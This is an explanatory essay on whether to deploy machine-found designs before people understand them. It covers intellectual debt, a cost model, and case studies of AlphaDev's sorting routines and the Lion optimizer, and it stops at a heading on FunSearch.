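# Explaining machine-made designs after deployment versus requiring legibility before it

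## What the two policies ask for and what each costs

A machine-found design is an algorithm, circuit, proof, strategy or program that an automated search or AI system produced. Some work before anyone can explain why. People can wait to use such a design until they understand it, or use it and look for the explanation afterwards. Engineers, mathematicians, doctors and regulators have made this choice in different ways.

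Suppose a delivery company uses a search program to find a better way to plan its vans' routes. The program returns a short routine that beats the old planner on every day of last year's records, keeps within the drivers' hours and saves fuel. The engineers read every line of it but can't explain why it does so well, because it divides the city along boundaries that match no road or district. A manager has to decide whether the vans will start following it on Monday.

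Software teams now make decisions of this kind, sometimes without noticing. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) gathers practitioners' accounts of working with AI tools, and one describes a state in which "the code works, the tests pass, the features ship" but the developers don't understand what they shipped. The team may not notice this until someone has to change the system or deal with an incident.

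The manager can follow one of two policies. A legibility-first policy allows a company to use a design only once people understand it. Under an explain-later policy, the company uses a tested but opaque design and looks for the explanation afterwards. A design is legible when a competent person can follow its workings well enough to predict, repair and modify it. It is opaque when it has been shown to work but nobody can yet follow its workings. A retrospective explanation is an account of how and why a design works, produced after the design was found. The explanation lag is the time between finding the design and having an adequate account of it.

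### Four meanings of "understood"

How much the legibility-first policy demands depends on what counts as understanding. Legibility is a matter of degree, as the computational biologist Matthew Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), and people say that they understand a design in at least four different situations:

- They know its specification. The delivery company can state exactly what a good plan is: every parcel delivered, no driver over hours, the least fuel.
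- They have verified it, which means that they have shown by proof or exhaustive test that it meets the specification. A year of old records is a sample, so the van routine has passed every test without anyone having verified it.
- They can trace its mechanism. An engineer could follow the steps from a list of addresses to a plan, predict what the routine will do when a bridge closes, and repair it if the plan is bad. A legible design, as defined above, is one that people understand in this sense.
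- They know the principle behind it well enough to reuse it on some other problem, such as where to put ambulance stations.

A result can be completely verified even when nobody can trace the mechanism behind it. The most extreme example so far comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with the company's model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

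Two of their four criteria concern the specification. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly that statement. The other two concern validity. Dozens of people compiled the library without errors, and several proof checkers accepted the exported proof. Such a checker relies on a small program, the kernel, which applies basic logical axioms and looks for gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. The *Hindustan Times* article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that these versions can be trusted together because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

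People had to check the specification separately because Lean shows only that an argument proves the claim at the top of a file. As the *Hindustan Times* pointed out in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, it cannot show that this claim is the Riemann Hypothesis. According to the same report, Alpöge called a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages unreadable, admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and said that he meant to understand the argument and write it up properly. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere in mathematics. So within about a day people had the specification and the verification, but still lacked the mechanism and the principle.

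A readable paper released with a verified proof does not necessarily explain that proof. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and a Lean version. A team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the two do not correspond, as the *Hindustan Times* reported in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who understands the paper has understood an argument that the computer did not check.

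A full record of what a system did also falls short of an explanation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes this distinction for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. It defines auditability as whether people can reconstruct an agent's actions, and legibility as whether they can understand them. The delivery company could log every turn of every van and be no closer to knowing why the routine draws its boundaries where it does.

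Four decades ago, the computer scientist Peter Naur proposed a practical test for understanding a program's mechanism. A programmer who understands a program can explain what it does, modify it, and diagnose it when it fails. *Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026) applies the test to AI-written software, using the example of an engineer who built the part of a payment service that retries failed payments. Over six months, AI tools rework that code. She approves each change, and every change passes its tests. Then customers find duplicate charges on their accounts. She first checks the safeguard she designed against duplicates and finds it working as intended. However, one of the changes gives each retry a new identifier, so the safeguard treats it as a new payment. Ginac offers the story as an illustration, not as evidence, but it shows how someone can review a design at every step and still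 fail Naur's test.

Which of the four meanings a person needs depends on the use. Many theorems in number theory hold only if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, and a verified proof confirms them at once, even if no one can follow it. Other benefits depend on people understanding the proof. In *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, IBTimes quoted Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, as saying that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". In October 2026, a proof from OpenAI simplified the research of a London number theorist named Kim, but he told the *Financial Times*, as *Vedomosti* (2026) relayed it, that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof even then.

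### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of law and technology at Harvard, wrote the best-known description of using answers first and explaining them later. In his essay *Intellectual Debt* (2019), he uses the title phrase for what accrues when people put off explaining the answers they use. He later developed the essay into a book chapter of the same name (2022). He took the idea from technical debt, the extra work that hasty changes to software create later.

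The time it takes to explain a discovery already in use varies widely. Zittrain writes that the explanation sometimes comes quickly. It can also take a century, as with aspirin, whose discovery he dates to 1897 and whose explanation he dates to 1995. Some discoveries are never explained, and this may prove true of some drugs on sale today whose mechanism nobody knows.

He does not object to borrowing as such, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He worries that without a theory of a system, people lose the early warning they would get when the theory stopped fitting, and learn of the trouble only when the system fails. He also expects debts to interact when one unexplained system's output feeds into another, and fears that research money will drift towards finding answers and away from explaining them.

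Zittrain proposes that society keep a balance sheet, a record of where it relies on answers that nobody can explain. Researchers would use it to decide which answers to explain first, based on the stakes. A pizza recipe could stay unexplained, but a health prediction should not. Because companies hold many of the systems as trade secrets, he suggests placing those in wide public use in escrow, where academics could examine them. He compares this with patent law, which requires an inventor to disclose a technique in return for protection.

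Zittrain does not specify a unit for the balance sheet. The simplest candidate is the explanation backlog, the number of designs in use that nobody has yet explained. But a plain count would treat a recipe and a payment system alike. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) gives a reason to weight the entries, because a single opaque but critical component can create high debt, while a programmer who delegates a great deal to AI can keep the debt low by checking and explaining the results. Ginac would record the share of a system's behaviour that no current maintainer can explain. Unlike a list of designs, that measure would show the debt rising when people leave or forget. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a formal economic model, defines the debt separately for each person, as the stock of AI-assisted outputs that he or she could not independently reproduce, verify or correct. For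 the van routine, Ginac's measure seems the most useful, since the company needs at least one person who can repair it, but nobody has yet shown how to measure that share cheaply.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that the metaphor of technical debt in machine learning wrongly implies that a debt-free state is achievable, when the problems it describes are permanent features of such systems. The same objection applies to intellectual debt. Debt ordinarily implies that repayment is possible, so calling every unexplained design a debt would hide the difference between explanations that are late and explanations that will never come. The drawbacks of the explain-later policy depend heavily on that difference.

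### The legibility tax and the cost of explaining later

The legibility tax is what people give up to have a design they understand. It can be delay, lasting performance loss or labour.

The loss from delay is the value that a working design would have produced while it was held back. Performance loss arises when people abandon the opaque design for a legible substitute that works less well, and it lasts as long as they use the substitute. The forum essay *limits to legibility* describes a pure case of this loss, in which people discard the output of a neural network that was much smarter than the reasoning they accepted instead. The loss need not be large. Mathematicians are still working through a 900-page rival draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI assistance. If it holds up, they will have a readable proof and will have lost no certainty.

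Labour is the work of tracing, documenting or rewriting a design until others can follow it. Engineers did this when they translated the sorting routines of AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, into readable C++ before release. The explain-later policy postpones this work. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) calls intellectual debt "a form of delayed labor", which is accurate as long as someone eventually does the work. Verification also takes labour. The mathematician Floris van Doorn told the German magazine Spektrum, in *Beweisprüfer und KI*, that putting a one-page textbook proof into checkable form takes days or even weeks. People could not have produced 17 million lines at that pace. AI systems have taken over much of this work, but Alpöge still has to do the explaining.

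Requiring legibility before deployment is a burden, but understanding a model can prevent harm. Wolters Kluwer's *Peeking Into the Black Box* retells a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), who trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. The model rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, but only because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of death. A hospital that followed the model would have turned such patients away. Testing the model against the same records would not have revealed the danger, because the prediction matched them. The researchers found it by inspecting what the model had learned.

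A small calculation compares these costs. Let *v* be the monthly value of the van routine, measured as the saving over the old planner. Let *T* be the number of months until someone explains the routine, and *H* the number of months the company would use it. Let *g* be the share of the value that a legible substitute would lose, and *r* the expected monthly harm from the opaque routine that understanding it would prevent.

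Waiting costs *vT*. Using the substitute costs *gvH*. Using the routine now and explaining it later costs *rT*, because the harm stops once the engineers understand the routine and repair it. If no explanation ever comes, the harm continues for the whole period of use and the cost is *rH*. For illustration, this section uses *v* = 100, *T* = 6, *H* = 60, *g* = 0.1 and *r* = 20, with money in thousands of dollars.

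| Option | Explanation after 6 months | No explanation ever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for the explanation | 600 | 6,000 |
| Use the legible substitute | 600 | 600 |
| Use now, explain later | 120 | 1,200 |

Explaining later costs a fifth as much as either alternative if the explanation arrives after six months, but twice as much as the substitute if it never arrives. The choice between explaining later and using the substitute therefore depends on whether *T* is finite. Waiting for an explanation that never arrives costs the most, because the company loses the routine's entire value.

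Explaining later beats the substitute only while *rT* is less than *gvH*, which on these numbers means an explanation within 30 months. A manager who is unsure whether an explanation will come can assign a probability to it. If it will either come in six months or never, explaining later has a lower expected cost than the substitute when the chance of six months exceeds five in nine. The lag doesn't affect the choice between waiting and explaining later, because both costs grow in proportion to it. That choice depends only on whether a month's harm is smaller than a month's value.

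If the substitute is ready on the first day, the company can also combine the options by running the substitute while engineers study the opaque routine, then switching when they finish. The company then loses *gvT*, or 60, which is less than the 120 it loses by explaining later. If the explanation never comes, the company keeps the substitute and loses 600. So when a good substitute is ready, explaining later is better only if the monthly harm is below the monthly performance loss, here 10, however long the lag is. If engineers must first build the substitute, the company loses the full monthly value of 100 until they finish.

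The arithmetic leaves out labour and spreads the harm evenly over the months, whereas the duplicate charges in Ginac's story arrived all at once. Its weakest assumption is probably that *T* is the same under every policy. While the routine is unused, the company loses 100 a month and can see the loss in its accounts. Once the vans are following the routine, the expected harm is 20 a month and may not show for years, so the company has less reason to pay anyone to study the routine. The study also gets harder, since, as Ginac argues, the cost of rebuilding a theory of a system rises with time and staff turnover. Deciding to explain later can therefore make *T* longer than the lag that made this policy look cheap.

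Writers disagree about how long the lag will generally be. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, thinks explanation may never catch up with the growing complexity of models. He finds this less troubling than it sounds, because a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are incorrect. Carter thinks institutions can shorten the lag. He opposes slowing down and wants public repositories for AI-generated findings and AI systems built to explain results instead of discovering them. His own example of an unexplained success is the diabetes drug metformin, which has been used for over 70 years although researchers still do not fully understand how it works.

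## AlphaDev's sorting routines and what was understood when they shipped

DeepMind's AlphaDev searches for short, fast programs. In April 2022 the maintainers of libc++, the C++ standard library of the open-source LLVM project, merged C++ versions of three of AlphaDev's sorting routines. Most people learned of this on 7 June 2023, when *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) described how the system had found them. The patch records show that the routines entered the library as readable code, with a comment above the one unusual function stating what it assumes. This counts against treating the case as a success for explaining designs after deployment, even though the routines had been in use for 14 months when the paper appeared.

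### Sorting networks

A library usually sorts a long list by splitting it into smaller and smaller pieces. Once a piece is down to a few values, the library calls a small routine for exactly that number. Sort 3, sort 4 and sort 5 handle three, four and five values. Sorting one large array can call these routines thousands of times, so engineers will work hard to remove a single instruction, the smallest step a processor carries out.

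The best routines people had for these sizes were sorting networks. In a diagram of one, each value travels along its own wire from left to right. A comparator links two wires and swaps their values if they are in the wrong order. The designer fixes the comparators in advance, so the routine makes the same comparisons whatever the data. One network with three wires, *A*, *B* and *C*, compares the values on *B* and *C*, then *A* and *C*, and then *A* and *B*. The first comparator puts the larger of its two values on *C*, the second leaves the largest of all three there, and the third puts the other two in order.

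A program can do all this without branches, which are if–else choices about what to run next, by using conditional moves, which copy a value only if the latest comparison came out a certain way. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine, 2023), a C library author's attempt to explain the discovery, breaks each comparator into four instructions: a temporary copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. Sort 3 also loads three values from memory and stores three back, for a total of 3 + 12 + 3 = 18 instructions. The same calculation gives 28 for sort 4, which has five comparators, and 46 for sort 5, which has nine.

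### How AlphaDev searched for shorter programs

AlphaDev writes programs in assembly, the written form of a processor's instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues set up the search as a single-player game in which AlphaDev starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per turn. After each turn, the game runs the partial program on a set of test inputs and records what is in memory and in the registers, the processor's few fast storage slots. AlphaDev earns a reward for correct outputs and for speed. For programs without branches, the researchers used length as the measure of speed because the two are closely correlated. For programs with branches, where length is not a reliable guide to speed, they timed the code on real machines.

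AlphaDev chooses its moves the same way as AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess, Go and shogi. A neural network reads the program so far and the state of the registers, then suggests instructions and estimates the eventual reward. A tree search explores the suggestions, and the finished games become training data for the network. Training took at most two days. It produced programs that passed every test but no explanation of why they worked.

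| Routine | Comparators | Human benchmark | AlphaDev's shortest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sort 3 | 3 | 18 instructions | 17 |
| Sort 4 | 5 | 28 | 28 |
| Sort 5 | 9 | 46 | 42 |

For sort 3, the researchers also proved by brute force that no program shorter than 17 instructions exists. The search covered about 10<sup>32</sup> programs and took more than three days even with shortcuts. The method is infeasible for sort 4 and above.

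The researchers compared AlphaDev with an older kind of search, which makes random changes to a program and tends to keep the ones that improve it. The older method failed to find the best programs when it started from nothing. But when it started from a near-optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on all three routines and used less computation. The new programs must therefore have been fairly close to ones people already had, which probably made them easier to explain.

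The published speed gains are for the C++ versions. Mankowitz and colleagues reported improvements of up to 70% for sequences of five elements and about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000. Their supplement breaks the results down by processor and type of number. The 1.7% is for 32-bit integers on an ARM processor. Across the nine combinations they tested, the change in the time to sort 262,144 elements ranged from a 2.8% reduction to a 1.2% increase.

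AlphaDev did not shorten sort 4, yet the new C++ version cut its running time by 57% to 75%, about as much as for sort 3 and sort 5. The old library code had branches, and the new code does not. Mankowitz and colleagues credit the large gains on short sequences to both the branchless code and AlphaDev's new trick, but the sort 4 result suggests that most of the gain came from the branchless code. That code uses sorting networks, which were already decades old.

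### The swap move

The new trick is what Mankowitz and colleagues call the AlphaDev swap move. It changes the last two comparators of the three-value network. Taken together, those comparators turn *A*, *B* and *C* into three outputs:

| Output | Ordinary network | With the swap move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | min(*A*, *B*, *C*) | min(*A*, *B*) |
| Second | max(min(*A*, *C*), *B*) | max(min(*A*, *C*), *B*) |
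| Third | max(*A*, *C*) | max(*A*, *C*) |

Only the first output differs. The first comparator has already ensured that *B* ≤ *C*, so min(*A*, *B*, *C*) = min(*A*, min(*B*, *C*)) = min(*A*, *B*), and the program does not need *C* for this output.

This removes one copy instruction from the assembly program. Just before the last comparison, one register contains min(*A*, *C*) and another still contains *A*. The older program copied min(*A*, *C*) over *A* in case min(*A*, *C*) was the smallest value. But *C* is at least as large as *B*, so if min(*A*, *C*) is smaller than *B*, it must be *A*, which is already in the right register.

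If *A* = 5, *B* = 2 and *C* = 7, the assumption holds, since 2 ≤ 7. The first output is min(5, 2) = 2, the second is max(min(5, 7), 2) = 5 and the third is max(5, 7) = 7, so the values come out in sorted order.

Exchanging the last two values gives *B* = 7 and *C* = 2. The first output is then min(5, 7) = 5, the second is max(min(5, 2), 7) = 7 and the third is max(5, 2) = 5. The result, 5, 7, 5, is out of order, and worse, the 2 has disappeared and there are two 5s.

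| Input | Does *B* ≤ *C* hold? | Ordinary comparators | Swap move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 2, 7 | Yes | 2, 5, 7 | 2, 5, 7 |
| 5, 7, 2 | No | 2, 7, 5 | 5, 7, 5 |
| 7, 7, 2 | No | 2, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 |

The ordinary comparators also need the assumption to get the order right, as the second row shows, but they only exchange values, so they can't lose one. This code can, which might surprise an engineer who knows ordinary networks and expects a misplaced comparator to leave a list slightly out of order. The error in the third row is harder to catch, because 7, 7, 7 is in order and would pass a test that checks only order.

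Users of the library can rely on the routine without knowing about the assumption, but a maintainer who reorders its steps or reuses part of it in another routine needs the explanation.

A second shortcut, the copy move, can be justified in the same way. In part of a network for eight values, the earlier comparators guarantee that *D* ≥ min(*A*, *C*), so max(*B*, min(*A*, *C*, *D*)) simplifies to max(*B*, min(*A*, *C*)). The library patch covers only three to five values and does not use the copy move.

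AlphaDev also found new routines for lists whose length can vary. The human benchmark for up to four values checks the length and calls the matching network. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three values and, if there is a fourth, runs a simplified sort 4, which again saves work by relying on the first three already being in order. This cut the program from 66 instructions to 37.

### From the patch to the paper

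Marco Gelmi, one of AlphaDev's developers, submitted the patch for review on 24 January 2022 under the title *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022). He wrote in the description that reinforcement learning, the training of a system by reward, had generated the functions, though he did not name AlphaDev. The reviewers therefore knew from the first day that a machine had found the code.

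Two days later a reviewer, Nikolas Klauser (2022), replied. He guessed that the conditional expressions were there to make the compiler, which translates C++ into machine instructions, produce conditional moves. He also asked why the patch covered only integers, and added that he hadn't "yet looked at the logic itself very closely". Arthur O'Dwyer (2022) then wrote that he too had only glanced at the code. Both noticed poor benchmark results for arrays of four, which O'Dwyer was willing to accept in exchange for better performance on large arrays.

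By 10 February the patch contained two named helper functions, one for an ordinary comparator and one for the swap move. O'Dwyer saw that calling them would needlessly copy the user's comparison function. The library had a test that should have caught this, so he asked Gelmi to find out why it hadn't and to add a regression test. The merged test file suggests that the old test missed the copies because it never ran the new routines. It sorted only pointers, and the routines apply only to numbers. The new version also sorts integers, including arrays of exactly three, four and five elements.

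Klauser merged the patch on 8 April, 74 days after Gelmi submitted it. *Nature* received the paper on 25 July 2022 and published it on 7 June 2023.

The two remarks about not having studied the logic date from the third day of a ten-week review, so they don't show how well anyone understood the routines by April. The merged LLVM code is better evidence. It includes a function named `__partially_sorted_swap` which, according to the comment above it, sorts three values assuming the second and third are already in order, the condition *B* ≤ *C*. Given 5, 7, 2, which breaks that condition, the C++ function returns 5, 7, 5, as the formulas predict.

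The rest of the merged code is even easier to read. Sort 4 is a standard network of five conditional swaps. Sort 3 is one conditional swap, then one call to the helper. Sort 5 calls the helper three times, and a reader can check the helper's assumption each time from the lines above. For example, the first call needs the fourth and fifth values to be in order, and the line just before it sorts them. If a maintainer moved that line below the call, sort 5 could lose a value.

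Each use of the helper also saves one instruction, which is why sort 3 goes from 18 instructions to 17 and sort 5 from 46 to 43. Mankowitz and colleagues had a 42-instruction sort 5 but chose the 43-instruction one for the library because it led to more efficient C++. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the legible substitute lost no performance. The main drawback was the work of reverse-engineering the assembly, which the researchers do not quantify.

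The merged design was therefore legible. Users ran the compiler's output from this C++ and never had to rely on AlphaDev's own assembly. The public account of the search came 14 months later, along with the names and formal analysis of the two moves.

That account did not make the mechanism easy for outsiders to follow. In the announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) described the moves as something that "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". On 12 June Justine ran the assembly fragment that DeepMind had published, and it wrongly turned 3, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 3. In Justine's transcription, the fragment sorts three different values only if the second is larger than the third, a condition the announcement did not mention. Justine wrote, "Now it makes sense," after reading the helper in the libc++ code and its 2022 comment, which explained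 the routine better than the announcement did.

Justine then translated the routines into plain C and marked the one instruction that AlphaDev had removed. The same essay includes a 13-instruction sort 3 for ARM64 processors. The proof that 17 is the minimum still holds, because it applies to the x86 instructions that AlphaDev used. ARM64 has an instruction that chooses between two values and puts the result in a third register, so the temporary copies are unnecessary. Justine's own sorting function ran faster without the small routines, at 275 megabytes a second against 255, though this was one program on one computer.

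### How maintainers have changed the code

Modifying a program is part of Naur's test, and the libc++ maintainers have done it without any help from AlphaDev.

On 30 March 2022, shortly before the AlphaDev patch went in, a contributor called nilayvaish proposed a change to the code around the routines (*Modify std::sort*, 2022). It split large arrays of numbers in a different way, based on the known algorithm BlockQuickSort, and made sorting numbers up to 50% faster. The small routines fitted into the revised function as before.

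Klauser (2024) changed the routines in August 2024, when he reorganised the file in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*. He had reviewed the original patch, so the library still had someone who knew its history. He replaced a special-purpose test for simple comparisons with a general one and removed some duplicate function names. He left the helper's arithmetic and comment unchanged, and both remain in LLVM's later version of the file, as does the sort 4 routine with five swaps.

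The clean-up also made each helper return a flag, which sort 3 stores in variables named "swapped". For the swap-move helper, the flag is false only if the third value is smaller than both of the others. The helper's assumption rules this out, so in correct use the flag is always true, even for 1, 2, 3, where nothing moves. Sorting is unaffected because the sorting code ignores the flag. Klauser may have intended the flag only as a cautious signal that something might have moved. Still, the variable's name would mislead a programmer who relied on it, even though the code is short and the assumption is stated directly above it.

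### Why the explanation was cheap

The programs were so short that a person can trace all 17 instructions by hand in an afternoon, and the new idea takes about six lines of C++. Engineers could also compare it with a well-understood design. Sort 3 had one fewer instruction than the known network, so they only had to explain why the missing instruction was unnecessary. The explanation was a single inequality that the previous step guarantees.

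Verification also took little computation. A program that only copies and compares values handles all inputs with the same order and ties in the same way. Counting ties, there are 13 possible orderings of three values, 75 of four and 541 of five, so 541 runs are enough to verify sort 5. The libc++ test suite already tried every ordering for arrays of up to eight elements. The AlphaDev patch added a check that the output contains the same values as the input, which catches outputs that are sorted but have the wrong values, such as 7, 7, 7.

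Even here, people needed some theory to know which tests were enough. Under the zero–one principle, an ordinary sorting network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones correctly sorts every list. For four values, this would reduce the tests from 75 to 16. But in the supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction assembly program that sorts all 16 lists and fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. A search that relied on the principle could have returned this program as a record, two instructions shorter than the real best. The researchers proved a condition under which the principle holds for assembly programs, and used it in their search for routines for six to eight values.

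### The VarInt and hashing routines

AlphaDev's other results lacked some of these advantages. VarInt is a format that Google's data-exchange software uses to store whole numbers, with fewer bytes for smaller ones. Each byte contains seven bits of the number and a continuation bit, which is 1 if another byte follows. The number 300 becomes 10101100 00000010. To decode it, a program removes the continuation bits and joins the remaining seven-bit groups in reverse order.

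AlphaDev found a decoder that used 27 instructions, compared with 31 for the human benchmark, and ran about three times as fast. Mankowitz and colleagues explained the trick behind it. A decoder normally needs one instruction to test the continuation bit and another to clear it, but AlphaDev's decoder does both with one subtraction. The first byte of 300, read as an ordinary number, is 172. Subtracting 128 clears the bit and leaves 44. Because the result is not negative, the processor's flag shows that the bit was set. If the byte were 5, the result would be negative, and the flag would show that the number was complete.

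The decoder's mechanism has a published explanation, but its 80 tests do not verify it the way 541 tests verify sort 5. AlphaDev was rewarded for correctness on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses, while five bytes can take about 1.1 trillion values. Anyone who wants to trust the decoder on other inputs has to test it much more widely or reason from the explanation.

Hashing is even further from the sorting case. A hash function turns a key, such as a user name, into a short code that a computer uses to find the matching record. A good function rarely gives two keys the same code. Mankowitz and Michi reported that AlphaDev had found a hashing routine for keys of 9 to 16 bytes that was 30% faster. They said it had been added to Abseil, Google's open-source collection of C++ code, earlier in 2023, and estimated that computers were running it trillions of times a day.

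The announcement does not explain how the routine works or why its collisions stay rare. The *Nature* paper, published the same day, mentions hashing only as something that AlphaDev could "in theory" improve, with the number of collisions as the measure of correctness. Engineers cannot test every possible key, since there are about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> keys of 16 bytes alone. They can count collisions on sample keys, but they need to understand the routine to know whether some other pattern of keys would produce many more. Abseil's code is public, and its maintainers may well understand the routine. Still, of the AlphaDev routines in use, this is the one whose published record looks most like deploying first and explaining later.

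## How long other machine-found designs took to explain

AlphaDev's developers could compare the design's 17 instructions with a known network, and they had a readable version before anyone used it. Google's Lion optimizer went into use before anyone had a theory of it, which came eight months after the paper on its discovery. DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve produced mathematical constructions that people could explain, at least in part, within weeks of publication. But nobody fully understands a circuit that a search program evolved in 1996, and wireless chips that Princeton engineers designed with deep learning in 2024 also seem to lack an explanation. The four colour theorem, which two mathematicians proved by computer in 1976, still has no short proof.

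### The Lion optimizer

To train a neural network, a program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. For each weight, it computes a gradient, which measures how the network's error, or loss, would change if that weight rose slightly. A rule called an optimizer then turns these gradients into adjustments. Large models are usually trained with AdamW, an optimizer that people designed by hand.

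Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, described a search for a better rule that started with 1,000 copies of AdamW. The search repeatedly copied a good program, changed the copy by inserting, deleting or altering one statement at random, and dropped the oldest program. It scored each new program on a small training task that took less than 20 minutes on one chip. One search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Starting from AdamW mattered, since the best of two million randomly generated programs was much worse than AdamW.

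By the end of a search, about 70% of a typical program's statements had no effect on its output. Software removed those automatically. The researchers then simplified the most promising program by hand:

- They deleted a hyperbolic cosine, because the program overwrote the result before using it.
- They deleted an arcsine and a step that capped large gradients, after finding that training went just as well without them.
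- Three lines squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result. This always gives +1 or −1, so they replaced the lines with the sign function.
- They merged two running averages into one.

The result was Lion. It keeps a running average of past gradients, called the momentum. At each step it blends the momentum with the current gradient, keeps only the sign of the blend, and moves every weight up or down by the same amount. It also shrinks each weight slightly towards zero, which is known as weight decay.

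Although every line of Lion was now readable, nobody could say what the rule achieved as a whole. Chen, Liang and colleagues suggested that the sign function adds noise that helps a network cope with new data. They cited an image model that made more errors on its training data under Lion than under AdamW but was 2% more accurate on other images. In their experiments, Lion's advantage shrank when the network saw fewer than 64 examples at a time, and on some large datasets there was no significant difference. Google was already using Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on its search advertisements.

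In *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*, submitted on 9 October 2023, a separate group at the University of Texas at Austin, Chen, Liu and colleagues, worked out which problem Lion solves. They first separated Lion into parts that people had already studied, though no existing theory covered the combination. The sign function appears in an older method, signed gradient descent, and the weight decay comes from AdamW. Lion also counts the current gradient about ten times more heavily than an ordinary running average would, much as Nesterov momentum does.

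Their main finding is that Lion minimises the loss while keeping every weight between −1/*λ* and +1/*λ*, where *λ* is the strength of the weight decay. A line of algebra shows where the limits come from. Let *x* be a weight, *ε* the step size and *s* the sign, which is +1 or −1. One step of Lion gives

new *x* = *x* + *ε*(*s* − *λx*) = (1 − *ελ*)*x* + *ελ*(*s*/*λ*).

The new weight is a weighted average of the old weight and either +1/*λ* or −1/*λ*. A weight between these two values therefore stays between them, and a weight outside them moves closer at every step. Weight decay in Lion thus imposes a hard limit, even though it looks like a gentle pull towards zero. When the researchers trained an image network with *λ* = 10, all its weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 within about 200 steps.

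They still had to show that Lion finds a good solution inside the limits. The obvious approach is to prove that the loss falls at every step, but it doesn't always fall, because momentum can carry the weights past a low point. So they looked for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases while the process runs. With *f* for the loss, *m* for the momentum (which here points downhill) and *c* for a constant that is never negative, theirs is in essence

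*H* = *f*(*x*) + *c* × the sum of (|*m*<sub>*i*</sub>| − *λx*<sub>*i*</sub>*m*<sub>*i*</sub>) over all the weights.

Inside the limits, *λx*<sub>*i*</sub> is between −1 and 1, so no term in the sum is negative, and every term is zero when the momentum is zero. The smallest possible value of *H* for a given set of weights is therefore the loss. Chen, Liu and colleagues proved that in a continuous-time version of Lion, *H* keeps falling until the weights reach a point where no small change within the limits would reduce the loss to first order. They found *H* by working backwards "with some guesswork" from two inequalities that hold for any convex function.

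An engineer can also use the theory to choose *λ*. For the loss (*x*<sub>1</sub> − 1.5)<sup>2</sup> + *x*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>, the best value of *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1.5. If *λ* is 0.5, the limits are −2 and 2, and Lion can reach the best value. If *λ* is 1.5, Lion stops at 0.67. On a standard set of small images, the final training loss began to rise only when *λ* passed 0.56, which fits the prediction that weight decay doesn't raise the training loss until the limits exclude the best solution.

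Finally, the researchers replaced the sign function with the gradient of any convex function. This gave a family of optimizers, Lion-K, that includes several older methods as special cases. *Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* shows that Muon, a newer optimizer for whole matrices of weights, belongs to the same family. With weight decay, Muon limits the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) modelled its proof on the one for Lion. So within about 20 months of the explanation, people understood the principle behind Lion well enough to reuse it on another design.

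Researchers still can't explain why Lion often beats AdamW. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion reaches a solution of its constrained optimization problem at the same rate per step as the simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent. Under this bound, halving the remaining error takes 16 times as many steps. The bound may be pessimistic, but it gives no reason to switch to Lion.

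Researchers have since automated part of the search for such proofs. *Toward a Systematic Understanding and Interactive Search of Lyapunov-Style Proofs in Optimization* (2026) starts from an exact convergence proof, often one that a computer helped to find, and converts it into an equivalent proof with a Lyapunov function. The method produced four new proofs, one of which revealed a new optimal algorithm. It could shorten the time needed to explain other optimizers, but only once someone has an exact proof to convert.

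### FunSearch's cap sets

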